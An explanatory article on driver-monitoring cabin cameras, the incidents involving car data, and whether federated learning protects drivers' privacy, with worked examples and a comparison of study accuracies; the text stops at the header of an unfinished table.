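# Privacy of driver-monitoring camera data under federated learning

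## What does a driver-monitoring camera record, and why is that a privacy concern?

A driver-monitoring system uses a camera facing the driver and software that estimates gaze, eyelid closure, head position and activity to warn a drowsy or distracted driver. Toyota introduced the first one in 2006, on Lexus models, and by 2008 a version in the Toyota Crown could track the eyelids. In 2017 General Motors put one in the Cadillac CT6 to check that drivers kept watching the road when they took their hands off the wheel on the motorway. For years these systems were mostly an extra on expensive cars. Since 7 July 2026 every new passenger vehicle sold in the EU must have a distraction-warning system, which in practice means a camera, and the rule covers an estimated 15 million vehicles a year, according to Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*.

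A driver-monitoring camera points at the driver's face for the whole drive. Some people would object to that alone, but the privacy concern also depends largely on where the images go. Carmakers can improve the software by training it on images from customers' cars, most obviously by uploading them. With federated learning, each car instead computes a software update from its own images and sends only the update. How much privacy this protects depends on what the camera captures.

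### From infrared frame to warning

The camera usually sits on the steering column or in the instrument cluster, next to small lamps that light the face in near-infrared. People cannot see that light, so the system works at night without dazzling the driver. The camera captures greyscale frames, typically thirty or more a second, and the software processes each one the same way.

1. It finds the face. A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, marks the part of the frame that contains one.
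2. It finds landmarks within the face: the corners of the eyes, the edges of the lids, the nose, the mouth.
3. It measures. The landmarks give the angle of the head and the gap between the lids. For gaze, many systems compare the centre of the pupil with the bright spot that the infrared lamp leaves on the cornea, because the distance between them changes as the eye turns.
4. It adds the measurements up over time and compares the total with a limit.
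5. If the total passes the limit, the car sounds a chime or shows a message.

Step 4 matters most, because a blink and a doze can look the same in a single frame. The classic measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of a period (often one minute) during which the lids cover at least 80% of the pupil. Distraction has several competing measures, which the British transport laboratory TRL reviewed in the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, written before the mandate took effect. One is the length of a single glance away from the road, for which the most widely accepted limit is two seconds. Another is total time looking away from the road, such as two seconds out of any six. A third is the share of a minute in which the gaze stays within 8 degrees of the centre of the road. The limits now in force in the EU are looser. According to Carscoops,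 they are 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds above that, and they apply when the driver is looking at the lower part of the cabin, where the screens and controls are.

Gaze angle alone doesn't show why a driver is looking away from the road. A driver who stares out of the side window may be talking to a passenger or waiting for a gap in traffic at a junction. TRL interviewed seven carmakers, six suppliers and the safety-rating body Euro NCAP, and found that some firms had begun using the turn signal and the car's speed to tell such cases apart. When sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, many systems fall back on head position, which is a rough guide to gaze. If the lenses block infrared, the system may have to rely on head position for the whole drive.

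### Cabin images and derived data

A driver-monitoring system produces two very different kinds of data, and much of the argument about the cameras confuses the two. Cabin images are the still images or video frames that the camera records. Derived data are what the software concludes from those images, such as "eyes closed for two seconds" or a distraction score for the journey.

Raw video takes up far more space than the data derived from it. A camera with one million pixels, at one byte each and thirty frames a second, produces 30 megabytes every second, or about 108 gigabytes an hour before compression. If the software reduces each frame to ten four-byte numbers, an hour of them comes to a little over 4 megabytes, about as much as one phone photo. A carmaker is unlikely to upload every frame of every journey, but uploading all the derived data would take little bandwidth, and the driver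 would not notice.

A car can discard its camera images and still keep information about the driver. For *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, McStay and Urquhart (2022) interviewed 13 experts on in-car sensing and followed industry webinars, where a Euro NCAP representative gave the industry's usual reassurance that the car senses and does not store. They call this position "sensing not storage". Suppose the software detects the start of fatigue and the car suggests upbeat music. Even if the car discards the images at once, the record of the music recommendation would still indicate that the driver may have been tired.

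EU law requires the mandatory warning systems to keep data in a closed loop and pass none of it on. According to Carscoops, privacy advocates complain that no independent auditor checks whether manufacturers comply. The same article repeats a report that Volvo processes driver-monitoring data on cloud servers, but this evidence is weak because the article took it from a security newsletter that cited the Belgian broadcaster VRT.

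### The safety case

The reason to accept this monitoring is that inattentive drivers kill people. The European Commission estimates that distraction plays a part in 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has estimated that it contributes to 16% of fatal collisions, 21% of injury collisions and 22% of all collisions in the United States. TRL thought these figures were probably too low, because investigators have trouble establishing what a driver was doing before a crash. Research on ordinary driving found that people were busy with something else for about 23.5% of their time at the wheel.

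Fatigue is even harder to count because police have no roadside test for it comparable to a breathalyser. NHTSA estimated that 91,000 police-reported crashes in 2017 involved drowsy drivers and caused nearly 800 deaths.

These numbers don't measure how many crashes a camera would prevent, because a warning helps only if it arrives in time and the driver heeds it. The Commission estimates that the regulation's whole package of safety features, which includes driver monitoring, emergency braking and speed assistance, could save 25,000 lives by 2038. Carscoops is among those that credit the whole figure to driver monitoring, but the cameras' own share is smaller.

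False alarms also reduce the safety benefit. The carmakers TRL spoke to worried that drivers who get too many wrong warnings will ignore the system or switch it off, and car reviewers in 2026 were still complaining of alerts that mistook normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness. TRL judged that a system that follows the driver's gaze some of the time is better than none, as long as it does not distract the driver or lose their trust. That seems right. Reducing false alarms is also carmakers' best argument for wanting the images, because a more accurate system is safer.

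### How the software learns, and why it needs customers' faces

The software that reads the driver's face is a neural network, called the *model*, and the numbers that training adjusts are its *model parameters*. Training uses images that people have labelled, for instance as "looking at the centre screen". The model takes an image and assigns a probability to each possible label. A standard formula, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, turns this into an error, which is about 0.51 at 60% and 0.01 at 99%. A calculation then produces the *gradient*, a list of how much the error would rise or fall if each parameter alone changed slightly. Each parameter takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error, so a parameter of 0.80 with a gradient entry of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.795. After many such steps, the model does well on its training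 images and on others that resemble them.

Test drives do not represent the whole driving public. Firms interviewed by TRL said the camera can be defeated by sunglasses, reflections on ordinary glasses, eye make-up, eye shape, squinting, beards, masks, a hand over a yawning mouth, long hair, hats and direct sun. They disagreed about some of these, with one firm reporting trouble with glasses but not make-up and another the reverse. They also had no common standard for how many people, or which kinds of people, to include in tests. Drivers' heights, seat positions and skin tones vary too, and training images underrepresent some skin tones, so a test fleet cannot cover every combination. Gawain Morrison, who founded the emotion-sensing company Sensum, told McStay and Urquhart that even large companies would struggle to create reliable training data of their own, and recommended a second wave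 of testing once the systems were in real-world use. Tesla has used real-world images to improve the software for its outward-facing cameras. Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin (2023) reported for Reuters, in *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*, that the cars once had difficulty backing out of garages because shadows and garden hoses confused the software. Tesla had staff label the objects in videos from inside garages, and the problem went away.

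### What else is in the picture

A gaze estimator needs only the driver's eyes and head, but the camera records everything else in view. Anyone who sees the frame can observe some of this information directly, while the rest would have to be inferred, which may not work.

A clear image of a face is enough for ordinary face-recognition software to identify the driver, so deleting the name from the file does not make a cabin image anonymous. Gilad Rosner, an identity-management specialist whom McStay and Urquhart interviewed, did not know whether carmakers would want to recognise drivers, and thought it was in their interest to be able to claim that nobody can link the data to the driver.

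A camera with a wide enough lens also records passengers, including children. In 2018, Affectiva, an emotion-recognition company that the driver-monitoring firm Smart Eye bought in 2021, described a cabin camera whose software could detect occupied seats, child seats, smartphone use, drowsiness and emotional state. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but finding faces, phones and child seats is routine for image recognition. The passengers never bought the car or accepted its terms.

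Detecting emotion is much less reliable. Developers say they can detect anger, fear, joy and other emotions, and McStay and Urquhart name Ford, Porsche, Audi, Hyundai, Toyota, Volkswagen and Jaguar among the carmakers that have deployed systems to track such states. Psychologists dispute whether facial expressions reliably reveal emotions. Karen Bennet, a developer who has worked with North American carmakers, considered the accuracy low. She told interviewers that she would love to see the technology banned until it improved, but she did not expect a ban and preferred agreed measurements.

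The inference can do harm even if its accuracy is low. Duncan Minty, an adviser on insurance ethics, explained that an insurer setting prices for a large group can tolerate being "a little bit inaccurate", and needs much better evidence only when it wants to reject a particular claim. A driver whom the software wrongly marks as angry could therefore be charged more.

Cabin images can reveal health information, some of it directly visible and some inferred. The software is designed to detect fatigue, which is a bodily state, and a frame may also show a bandage, an oxygen tube or a drooping eyelid. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy specialist, wanted emotional data to have the same protection as medical records. There is a fear that carmakers or insurers will diagnose drivers from cabin images, but none of the incidents described below involves this.

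The time and place attached to an image reveal more about a driver's daily routine than the image alone. Together, they record who was in the car, with whom, when, and where. Minty gave the example of a driver whose frequent trips to the gym or the pharmacy would give a health insurer a reason to adjust the premium. Location data is enough to infer these habits, and the camera would add certainty about who was driving.

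The experts also expected the data to be put to more uses. Gary Burnett, who studies human factors in driving, saw clear scope for manufacturers to use it for product development and marketing. Morrison pointed to the sums carmakers had invested and the pressure to earn them back. He also said that if a tired driver ignores the car's warning and crashes, somebody will want the record of that warning. These are informed guesses about incentives, made in the spring and summer of 2020 by 13 people, several of them with a stake in the industry or its standards.

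### What has happened so far

None of the best-documented privacy scandals involves images from a built-in driver-monitoring camera in a privately owned car, but they show what companies have done with related kinds of data.

The Tesla case is the one involving images. Nine former employees told Stecklow and colleagues that groups of staff shared videos and pictures from customers' cars on the company's internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. As far as the published accounts describe them, the cameras faced outwards. The recordings showed streets, crashes, driveways and the insides of garages. One showed a naked man walking up to a car, and another showed a car hitting a child on a bicycle. Many of those sharing the recordings were data labellers, who marked objects in images to train the software. One said that staff could see customers "doing laundry and really intimate things".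 Tesla described the recordings as anonymous in its privacy notice, but seven former employees said that the program they used could show where a recording came from, which might be somebody's home.

The evidence is limited. Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees, but only about a dozen would answer questions, all of them anonymously. The reporters never obtained any of the images, and some of the people they reached had seen sharing only for legitimate work purposes. Still, images could be shared for amusement without a conspiracy, because people have to look at training images to label them and will sometimes find them funny.

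Few legal consequences followed. US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Elon Musk on 14 April 2023 to ask, among other things, whether executives had known. A Tesla owner sued on behalf of himself and his son. According to the legal news service Law360, Tesla replied that the owner had based his suit on a news article about unidentified recordings, and in October 2023 a federal judge in California sent the case to private arbitration. The judge ruled that the father's signature on the order agreement also bound the child.

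General Motors sold driving data, though not camera data, from its Smart Driver feature. Launched in 2015 as an aid to safer driving, Smart Driver recorded hard braking and acceleration, sharp cornering, high speeds, seat-belt use, late-night driving and trip times. Oregon's complaint alleges that GM sold this data to the data broker Verisk from 2015 and to LexisNexis Risk Solutions from 2019, and that the brokers turned it into driver reports and ratings that some insurers used to set rates. According to *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026), GM also collected each car's precise location every three seconds from ignition, starting in 2018, and allegedly told 370,000 drivers that they were not in the programme when they were. The states counted nearly 10.3 million affected drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver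 Privacy Claims*. GM received a little over $20 million, or about two dollars a driver.

The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, took action against GM in January 2025. GM (2025) responded that it had already closed Smart Driver the year before and ended its dealings with both brokers. The final FTC order, issued in January 2026, bars GM from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For twenty years, GM must also get drivers' express consent, with some exceptions. California settled for $12.75 million in May 2026. Its attorney general said the location data could identify people's "everyday habits and movements" (Insurance Journal, *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, 35 states and the District of Columbia announced a separate $220 million settlement. GM did not admit wrongdoing.

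The Smart Driver data were derived data, in this case short records of events that needed little bandwidth to send and were easy to link to a name. The same database could hold "eyes off the road for four seconds" alongside "braked hard at 23:40". Nobody has shown a carmaker selling distraction scores in this way, but GM found buyers for very similar data, and a safety feature was enough of a reason to collect it.

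Truck drivers have sued over cameras that film the cab. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets individuals sue for damages. In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a federal judge in Illinois let a truck driver proceed with the claim that a fleet camera had scanned his face without that consent. The judge found the claim legally sound but did not decide whether the scanning took place. Trucking firms also face other biometric suits, which people sometimes count as camera cases. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* describes a June 2026 decision granting class status to a former employee of Universal Intermodal Services over workers' biometric data, but it does not mention a camera. The sums at stake are probably shrinking, because Illinois amended the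 Act in 2024 and a federal appeals court applied the amendment to older cases in 2026. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) expect this to lower settlements.

The 2026 disputes involved people who had never signed up for a fleet camera. In July a woman posted a video of a camera she had found on the dashboard of an Audi, which reminded her aloud to wear a seat belt and drive safely. TechSpot's *Woman discovers a hidden AI camera in her rental car* (2026) calls the car a rental, while Carscoops' *Woman Says Her Audi Loaner Came With An AI Camera* (2026) calls it a loaner. Lytx, a San Diego company that supplies vehicle fleets, made the camera. Its cameras detect phone use, smoking, eating, drinking, tailgating and missing seat belts, and can store up to 400 hours of video. TechSpot thought the dealer might have installed the camera without Audi's involvement.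 The woman made her complaint on social media, and no court has ruled on it.

The same month, plaintiffs sued the fleet-software company Motive Technologies in California, accusing it of secretly running a mass licence-plate surveillance network through its software (Law360, *Tech Co.'s 'Mass Surveillance' Tracks U.S. Drivers, Suit Says*). The allegation concerns other people's cars rather than the driver's face.

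How much a cab camera records depends on its settings. Lytx lets the fleet operator choose between triggered and continuous recording, and the driver has no obvious way to tell which is on. Klepper (2026), in *It's about safety, not a peep show*, a trucking lawyer's column, argues that modern cab cameras do not film all day but keep a short clip when an event such as hard braking triggers them. That is a reasonable defence for fleets that use triggered recording. Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warned fleet managers that the states' differing wiretap, biometric and notice laws expose fleets to serious legal risk, and treated notice and consent as crucial.

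### What people object to

Direct evidence of what drivers think is limited, despite the volume of argument. McStay and Urquhart talked to experts, and the other testimony comes from people who had a particular reason to complain. In the available accounts, people seldom object only to being filmed for safety. The woman in the Audi had not known about the camera before she got in, and she is a medical professional who holds private conversations with patients while driving. Tesla's former labellers disagreed. Two saw no problem, reasoning that customers had consented or had long ago given up expecting privacy. Three were troubled, one of whom doubted that buyers knew how staff treated their recordings.

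Consent is the weak point in nearly all of these accounts. A buyer may have ticked a consent box on a touchscreen, but passengers and people who borrow, lease or buy the car second-hand often have not. McStay and Urquhart add a problem specific to this technology, because cabin sensing is meant to go unnoticed and people may not realise they are giving anything away.

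## How does federated learning train on images that stay in the car?

Federated learning trains a model in the cars instead of in a company's data centre. The cars send updates to a server, which combines them into one shared model. Google developed the method for phones and first used it for word prediction on its Gboard keyboard. In 2017 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published *federated averaging*, a rule for combining the updates. Most later work on cars uses this rule, according to the 2023 survey *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* by Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues.

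### One round

Training proceeds in *rounds*, and each round has five steps.

1. The *server operator*, which may be the carmaker, a supplier or a cloud company, chooses some cars to take part. A suitable car has a good connection, spare computing power and enough labelled images.
2. The server sends those cars the current model parameters.
3. Each car trains its copy on its own images in the ordinary way.
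4. Each car sends back a *model update*, along with the number of images it used. The update is either a gradient or the change in the parameters after local training.
5. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the shared model. Then the next round starts.

Federated averaging gives each car a weight in proportion to its number of images. If car *k* holds nₖ images, all the cars together hold n, and wₖ is the value of some parameter in car *k* after local training, the new shared value is

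w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

where K is the number of cars taking part. Suppose cars A, B and C hold 200, 100 and 100 images. The total is 400, so A has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. One parameter starts the round at 0.80. After local training it stands at 0.76 in car A, 0.84 in car B and 0.90 in car C. The new shared value is 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.90, which is 0.815. The server repeats this for every parameter in the network. If the cars send changes instead (−0.04, +0.04 and +0.10), the weighted average is +0.015 and the shared parameter again ends up at 0.815.

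This weighting treats every image equally, so people who drive more have more influence on the model. In *Drowsiness Detection Using Federated Learning* (Dautov and Husom, 2024), one of the 28 drivers had 2,892 images and another had 415, so the first counted about seven times as much as the second.

### One gradient or many local steps

In the simplest version, each car computes one gradient over all its images and sends it. The weighted average of those gradients equals the gradient a single computer would compute from all 400 images, because both calculations add up 400 per-image gradients and divide by 400. A round therefore matches one step of pooled training, in which one computer holds everyone's images. But a network may need thousands of steps, and each would require another exchange with the fleet.

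Federated averaging needs fewer rounds because each car takes many steps before it sends anything. Suppose the *batch size*, the number of images whose gradients the car averages in one step, is 20. Car A then takes 10 steps to go through its 200 images once, and 50 steps to go through them five times. Five passes per round is a common choice. *Lightweight 2D-1D CNN for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection with Federated Learning* (Guettas, Ayad and Kazar, 2026) used five passes per round for 300 rounds, while Dautov and Husom used ten passes per round for 10 rounds.

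After the first local step, however, the cars are no longer training the same model. Suppose two cars have equal numbers of images and a model with a single parameter, w. In one car the error is w², which is lowest at 0. In the other it is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and rises more steeply. Pooled training would settle at 0.9, where the combined error is lowest. But if each car trains until its own error is as low as possible, one sends 0 and the other sends 1, and the server averages them to 0.5. Further rounds don't help, because each car returns to the same value it sent before. If the cars instead sent a single gradient each round, the model would reach 0.9, given small enough steps.

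Researchers call this problem *client drift*. Real cars stop training well before they reach their own lowest error, so the damage is usually smaller than in the example. Another remedy, FedProx, adds a penalty to each car's error that grows with the square of the distance between its parameters and the shared ones. The number of local steps also affects how much of an image someone could reconstruct from an update.

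### How much the car sends

Chellapandi and colleagues count lower network traffic among the main advantages of federated learning, but this depends on how many images the cars would otherwise upload. A compact image network with 2.2 million parameters, at 4 bytes each, is about 8.8 MB. A car that takes part in 120 rounds uploads about 1.06 GB and downloads about as much again. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, takes 150,528 bytes, so 1,000 of them take about 150 MB. A carmaker that collected 1,000 such images from each car would need about a seventh of the upload, and less if it compressed them.

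Federated learning and uploading images send the same amount of data at around 7,000 uncompressed images, which a camera running at thirty frames a second records in under four minutes. Federated learning therefore sends far less data than continuous video would, but it can send more than a well-chosen set of still images. Its main benefit is that the car sends model parameters instead of images of drivers' faces.

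Engineers can shrink the updates by keeping part of the network fixed or by using a smaller network. In *Peer-to-Peer Federated Continual Learning for Naturalistic Driving Action Recognition*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2023) started from a network that had learned general features from a large photo collection and kept its lower layers fixed, which cut each transfer from 83 MB to 52 MB. Their system, FedPC, also has no server. Each car trains the model and passes it directly to another car, which continues the training. Guettas and colleagues built a smaller network that processes only images of the eyes. It takes up about half a megabyte at most, so 300 uploads would come to less than 160 MB.

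Cars can also train together without sending any parameters. In *FedADAS*, Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues (2026) had every car run its own model on the same shared set of images and send only the predictions. The server averages them, and each car trains its model to match the averages. If three cars put the probability of a yawn in some image at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, all three train towards 0.7. This method sent 0.02 MB per round, compared with 199.4 MB for exchanging the parameters of their larger network. It also lets different cars run different networks, which plain parameter averaging does not.

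The shared set of images is a privacy risk, as Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiments, each car contributed nearly 10% of its own images to the set, so some drivers' faces left the car and the other cars received them. A carmaker could avoid this by using images of paid volunteers, but the method works badly unless the shared images resemble what customers' cameras record.

### A few drivers in each car

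Pooled training mixes images of many people in every batch, but a family car may record only two drivers, from one camera angle and in one interior. Most drivers will also produce few examples of drowsiness. If nearly all of a car's images show an alert driver, the model trained there can lower its error by labelling everything "alert", and the car's update then pushes the shared model in that direction.

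The car also adds to these differences. Yuan and colleagues tested FedPC on two public datasets. State Farm shows 26 drivers doing ten things, such as texting, drinking or reaching behind, while a truck towed their vehicles along the street. The dataset from the AI City Challenge, a computer-vision contest, shows 35 drivers in parked cars. When they plotted the images, the State Farm drivers fell into three clusters and the AI City drivers into two, matching the number of vehicles in each dataset. A carmaker has an advantage because it fits the same camera in the same place across a model line. It could train a separate model for each line, and Yuan and colleagues suggest grouping cars by type and make for this reason.

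Another answer is *personalisation*, in which each car continues training the model on its own images after the last round and keeps the result. This suits a car that always has the same driver. It is less useful for a rental car, and it needs labelled images of every new driver.

### Training on the car's own computer

Training takes more computing power and memory than running a finished network, because the computer must keep the intermediate results for every image until it has worked out the gradient. Mujtaba and colleagues timed training on two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson AGX Orin and the Jetson Nano. Their smallest network took about 6 minutes on the Orin and 9.5 minutes on the Nano to go through the full training set once. YOLO11x, a large network that also marks where the mouth is, took about 5 hours on the Orin and 13 hours on the Nano. In the federated experiment, where each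 car trained on only one driver's images, a round took 5 to 15 seconds on these boards.

That makes small networks look practical. But the boards are general-purpose hardware, and a production car would have to train while its processor also ran the warning system, or wait until the car was parked.

Doshi and Yilmaz (2022), in *Federated Learning-based Driver Activity Recognition for Edge Devices*, moved most of the computation back to the server. Each car runs a small 8-layer network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which the server uses to train a much larger 56-layer network. This reduces the computation in the car, but the car now sends data about each individual image, which is closer to sending the image itself than sending an averaged update is.

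Local training also requires the car to store images until the next round, or for several rounds if it reuses them. A system that only issues warnings can discard each frame within a fraction of a second. The industry's usual reassurance, "sensing not storage", therefore does not apply to a car that trains locally.

### Who labels the images?

In ordinary training, people look at the images and label them, which is how Tesla's staff came to see inside customers' garages. If the images never leave the car, nobody at the company can label them, so the car has to produce the labels itself, which it can do in a few ways.

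The car can label images using the driver's actions. A driver who presses an icon on the touchscreen was very probably looking at the screen just before, so the car can label those frames "looking at the centre screen". Dismissing a drowsiness warning is only weak evidence of a false alarm, because tired drivers dismiss correct warnings too.

The car can also prompt drivers to rate their own sleepiness. The drowsiness recordings that Guettas and colleagues used came with the volunteers' own ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The researchers counted ratings below 4 as awake and above 6 as drowsy, and left out ratings from 4 to 6. Only five of the 14 volunteers had usable recordings in both states. Drivers prompted on the motorway would probably rate themselves less carefully than volunteers in a sleep study.

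A larger, more accurate network can also label the images to train the smaller one. This is inexpensive and needs nothing from the driver. But if the larger network mistakes a certain eye shape for drowsiness, the smaller one will learn the same mistake, and no person will see the images to catch it.

People would still need to see some footage. They have to label the images used to train the first version of the model and those used to test whether each new version is better. If the system keeps failing for drivers with long fringes, engineers will also want to see an example. Automatic labels need checking, and even human labels can be poor. Lindskog, Spannagl and Prehofer (2024), in *Federated Learning for Drowsiness Detection in Connected Vehicles*, used YawDD, a public set of videos of drivers yawning, talking and driving normally. They found that the "yawning" labels included several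 seconds before and after the yawn, so they relabelled all 127,887 frames individually. A carmaker could not correct labels this way for images it never receives.

The sensible source for this footage is volunteers, either people paid to drive test cars or customers who agree to send particular clips. Far fewer people would then risk having staff look at their recordings, but the volunteers would still face that risk. None of the driver-monitoring studies tested labelling inside a car. They all used research datasets, where the labels came with the images or the researchers supplied them.

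### How accurate are the resulting models?

The studies trained their models to recognise different things and divided the images among simulated cars in different ways, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The table also includes FedTOP, a system that Yuan, Su and Wang (2023) describe in *Federated Transfer-Ordered-Personalized Learning for Driver Monitoring Application*.

| Study | Dataset | Simulated cars | Federated accuracy | Pooled accuracy |
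|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindskog and colleagues | YawDD | 2 to 40 | 99.2% with 2 cars, slightly lower with 40 | No test of their own |
| Doshi and Yilmaz | State Farm | 4 | "Quite close" to pooled, shown only in charts | 98.9% |
| Dautov and Husom | Driver Drowsiness Dataset | 28 | 66% at best, 50% after the last round | 83% |
| Guettas and colleagues | DROZY | 5 | 95.3%; 77.9% on new drivers | 99%; 98.1% on new drivers |
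| Yuan and colleagues (FedTOP) | State Farm; Drive&Act | 20; 12 | On new drivers, 92.3%; 96.0% after personalisation | No test |
| Yuan and colleagues (FedPC) | State Farm; AI City | About 21; 28 | Shown only in charts | No test |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | YawDD | 3 to 115 | Plain averaging: 99.8% with 3 cars, 76.4% with 115 | 99.4% in a separate test |

The 99.2% from Lindskog and colleagues is the most impressive figure but probably the least informative. They divided the frames at random, so every simulated car held a mixture of many drivers, which no real car would. They also chose the test frames at random from the same videos. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the network had probably trained on a close copy of most of the test frames. The figure shows that federated averaging works when every car's images look alike, but it is little evidence of how well the network would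 handle a driver it has never seen.

Doshi and Yilmaz tried a harder version in which each of their four cars saw only some of the activities, and reported that accuracy stayed close to the pooled result. Still, four cars and 26 drivers make for a mild test. Their work on the AI City videos also suggests how much tests on still images overstate these systems' performance. The task was to find when each activity started and stopped, to within a second. Their network, trained on pooled data, came fifth in the contest with an F1 score of 0.29 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed activities and false alarms.

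Accuracy drops when each car holds only one driver's images. Dautov and Husom used the same network and total number of passes over the data for pooled and federated training. The pooled model reached 83% accuracy, while the federated model peaked at 66% after two rounds and fell to 50% by the tenth, which is no better than chance for classifying drivers as "drowsy" or "not drowsy". Ten local passes per round is a lot, so client drift is a likely cause. They were not trying to build the best possible detector, and more tuning might have improved the result.

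Guettas and colleagues used far more rounds and got better results, at least for the five people in the training data. For eight people outside it, accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 98.1% for pooled training. The federated model correctly labeled only 9.5% of the clips of one sleepy volunteer, so it would usually have called this person awake. It correctly labeled 40% of the clips of another volunteer, who was alert and would have received frequent false alarms. The pooled model labeled every clip of both volunteers correctly. A real fleet would have many more than five training drivers, but this kind of error matters most for safety.

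Personalisation, which meant five further training passes over a new driver's own images, raised FedTOP's accuracy at recognising new drivers' activities from 16% to 92.3% on State Farm, where guessing among ten activities would give about 10%. On Drive&Act, where 15 people sat in the same car with the same camera, accuracy rose from 23% to 96.0%. But those passes used 70% of the new driver's images, all with correct labels, which a customer's car would have to produce for itself. Yuan and colleagues did not report how well a network would do if it trained only on the new driver's images, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the other drivers' data.

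FedPC included that comparison, though only in charts, along with federated averaging and FedProx. Passing the model from car to car gave better accuracy than averaging for other people's images in State Farm, but worse accuracy for those in AI City. Every method did poorly on entirely new drivers until the model had trained on some of their images.

Mujtaba and colleagues ran the largest test, with up to 115 cars and one driver in each. With their larger network, the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell steadily from 99.8% with three cars to 96.0% with 25, and then to 76.4% with 115. The last drop is partly due to a change of camera position, from the dashboard to the rear-view mirror, in the 115-car test. With 115 cars, their own method, which exchanges predictions, was 98.2% accurate on each car's own driver but 77.6% accurate on other cars' drivers, barely better than averaging.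 With their smallest network, it was 67.6% accurate on other cars' drivers, compared with 81.7% for averaging.

These results suggest that federated learning can come close to pooled training when the cars' images are similar, but loses accuracy when each car has its own driver. I expect the accuracy gap to narrow in a fleet of a hundred thousand cars, because more drivers would give the shared model more variety to learn from and identical cameras would remove one source of trouble. None of these studies tested that, so the size of the loss at that scale is unknown.

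### Did anyone check what the updates reveal?

None of the seven studies measured how much private information leaks from what the cars send. Most assumed that keeping the images in the car was enough to protect privacy. Lindskog and colleagues wrote that sending parameters gives an attacker less to work with, but they did not test this by trying an attack. The FedTOP study also describes its system as privacy-preserving without testing that claim. Doshi and Yilmaz made the same assumption, even though one of their two methods sends features of individual images.

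In the procedure Dautov and Husom describe, each car sends its update separately to the server, which then combines them, although they write that the server sees only combined updates. FedPC removes the server, which Yuan and colleagues say also removes the privacy problems on the server's side. But the next car then receives a model just trained on the previous driver's face, and whoever controls that car could examine the model.

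Two of the groups were more careful, though neither ran an attack of its own. Guettas and colleagues warned that updates may leak sensitive information. Mujtaba and colleagues discussed attacks that reconstruct training images and cited other people's experiments to argue that predictions reveal less than gradients do. Chellapandi and colleagues describe a normal round in which each car protects its parameters by adding random noise before sending them, but the accuracy figures in the table come from training without that noise. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026) does test attacks and defences, using simulated cars that each hold images of three to five drivers.

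### Is anyone using it?

These studies contain no evidence that any carmaker or supplier uses federated learning to train cabin-camera software in production. All seven simulated the cars with public datasets, mostly on desktop or data-centre graphics processors. Mujtaba and colleagues came closest to testing in a vehicle when they timed the Jetson boards. A carmaker could still be running such a system privately without having published anything about it.

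The car industry is interested. Two of the three researchers behind the YawDD study, Lindskog and Prehofer, worked for the German arm of DENSO, a large Japanese car-parts supplier. *QoS-Aware Federated Learning for Multimodal In-Cabin Interaction in Smart Vehicles* (2026) came out of an EU co-funded project on software-defined vehicles. Drivers may be harder to persuade. Yuan and colleagues, writing about FedPC, expected many drivers to be reluctant to take part because of worries about safety, privacy and the cost of the data connection, and they had no incentive scheme to offer.

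## Which privacy risks go away when images stay on the vehicle, and which remain?

Federated learning replaces one flow of data out of the car, the images that a carmaker would otherwise upload for training. A connected car with a cabin camera can have several other flows, most of which federated learning does not affect. How much it protects a driver depends on who wants the information and how they could get it.

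### Who might learn something

The server operator is in the best position to learn private facts from the updates, because every car sends its update to the operator's computer. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of attacker with full access to that computer. With an *honest-but-curious server*, the attacker follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn private facts from what the cars send, as an engineer might by looking through stored updates. With a *malicious server*, the attacker also interferes with the training, for instance by altering the model sent to the cars. The attacker could be carmaker staff, a supplier's contractor, an administrator at the cloud company or a hacker who has broken in. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that most research assumes the server is trustworthy,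 although its operator may be curious or someone may have hijacked it.

Engineers who work only with the combined models see less than the person running the server, so a scheme can protect drivers well against these engineers without protecting them at all against that person.

An eavesdropper on the network could intercept updates on their way to the server. *SecureDrive-FL* treats this as a serious threat because carmakers, insurers and outside companies may all run parts of the cloud systems. When an attacker tampered with intercepted updates, the accuracy of plain federated averaging fell from 93.8% to 10.4%. That drop shows damage to the model, but the researchers did not measure what an eavesdropper could learn about a driver. Ordinary encryption of the connection would hide the updates from an outsider, but the outsider could still see when the car connected and roughly how much data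 it sent.

Other cars in the scheme receive the shared model, so an attacker who takes full control of one car's computer can read the model in every round that car joins and compare the versions. The attacker doesn't see any other car's individual update, except in serverless systems such as FedPC.

The finished model reaches even more people because the carmaker installs it in every car in the line. An attacker with limited access can feed it images and read its outputs, while one who fully breaks into the car's computer can copy its parameters.

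The remaining parties don't need to attack the training. A thief, a later owner or a mechanic may have physical access to the car. An employer, an insurer or the police can ask a company for whatever data it holds.

### Where the data goes

| Flow | What leaves the car | Effect of federated learning |
|---|---|---|
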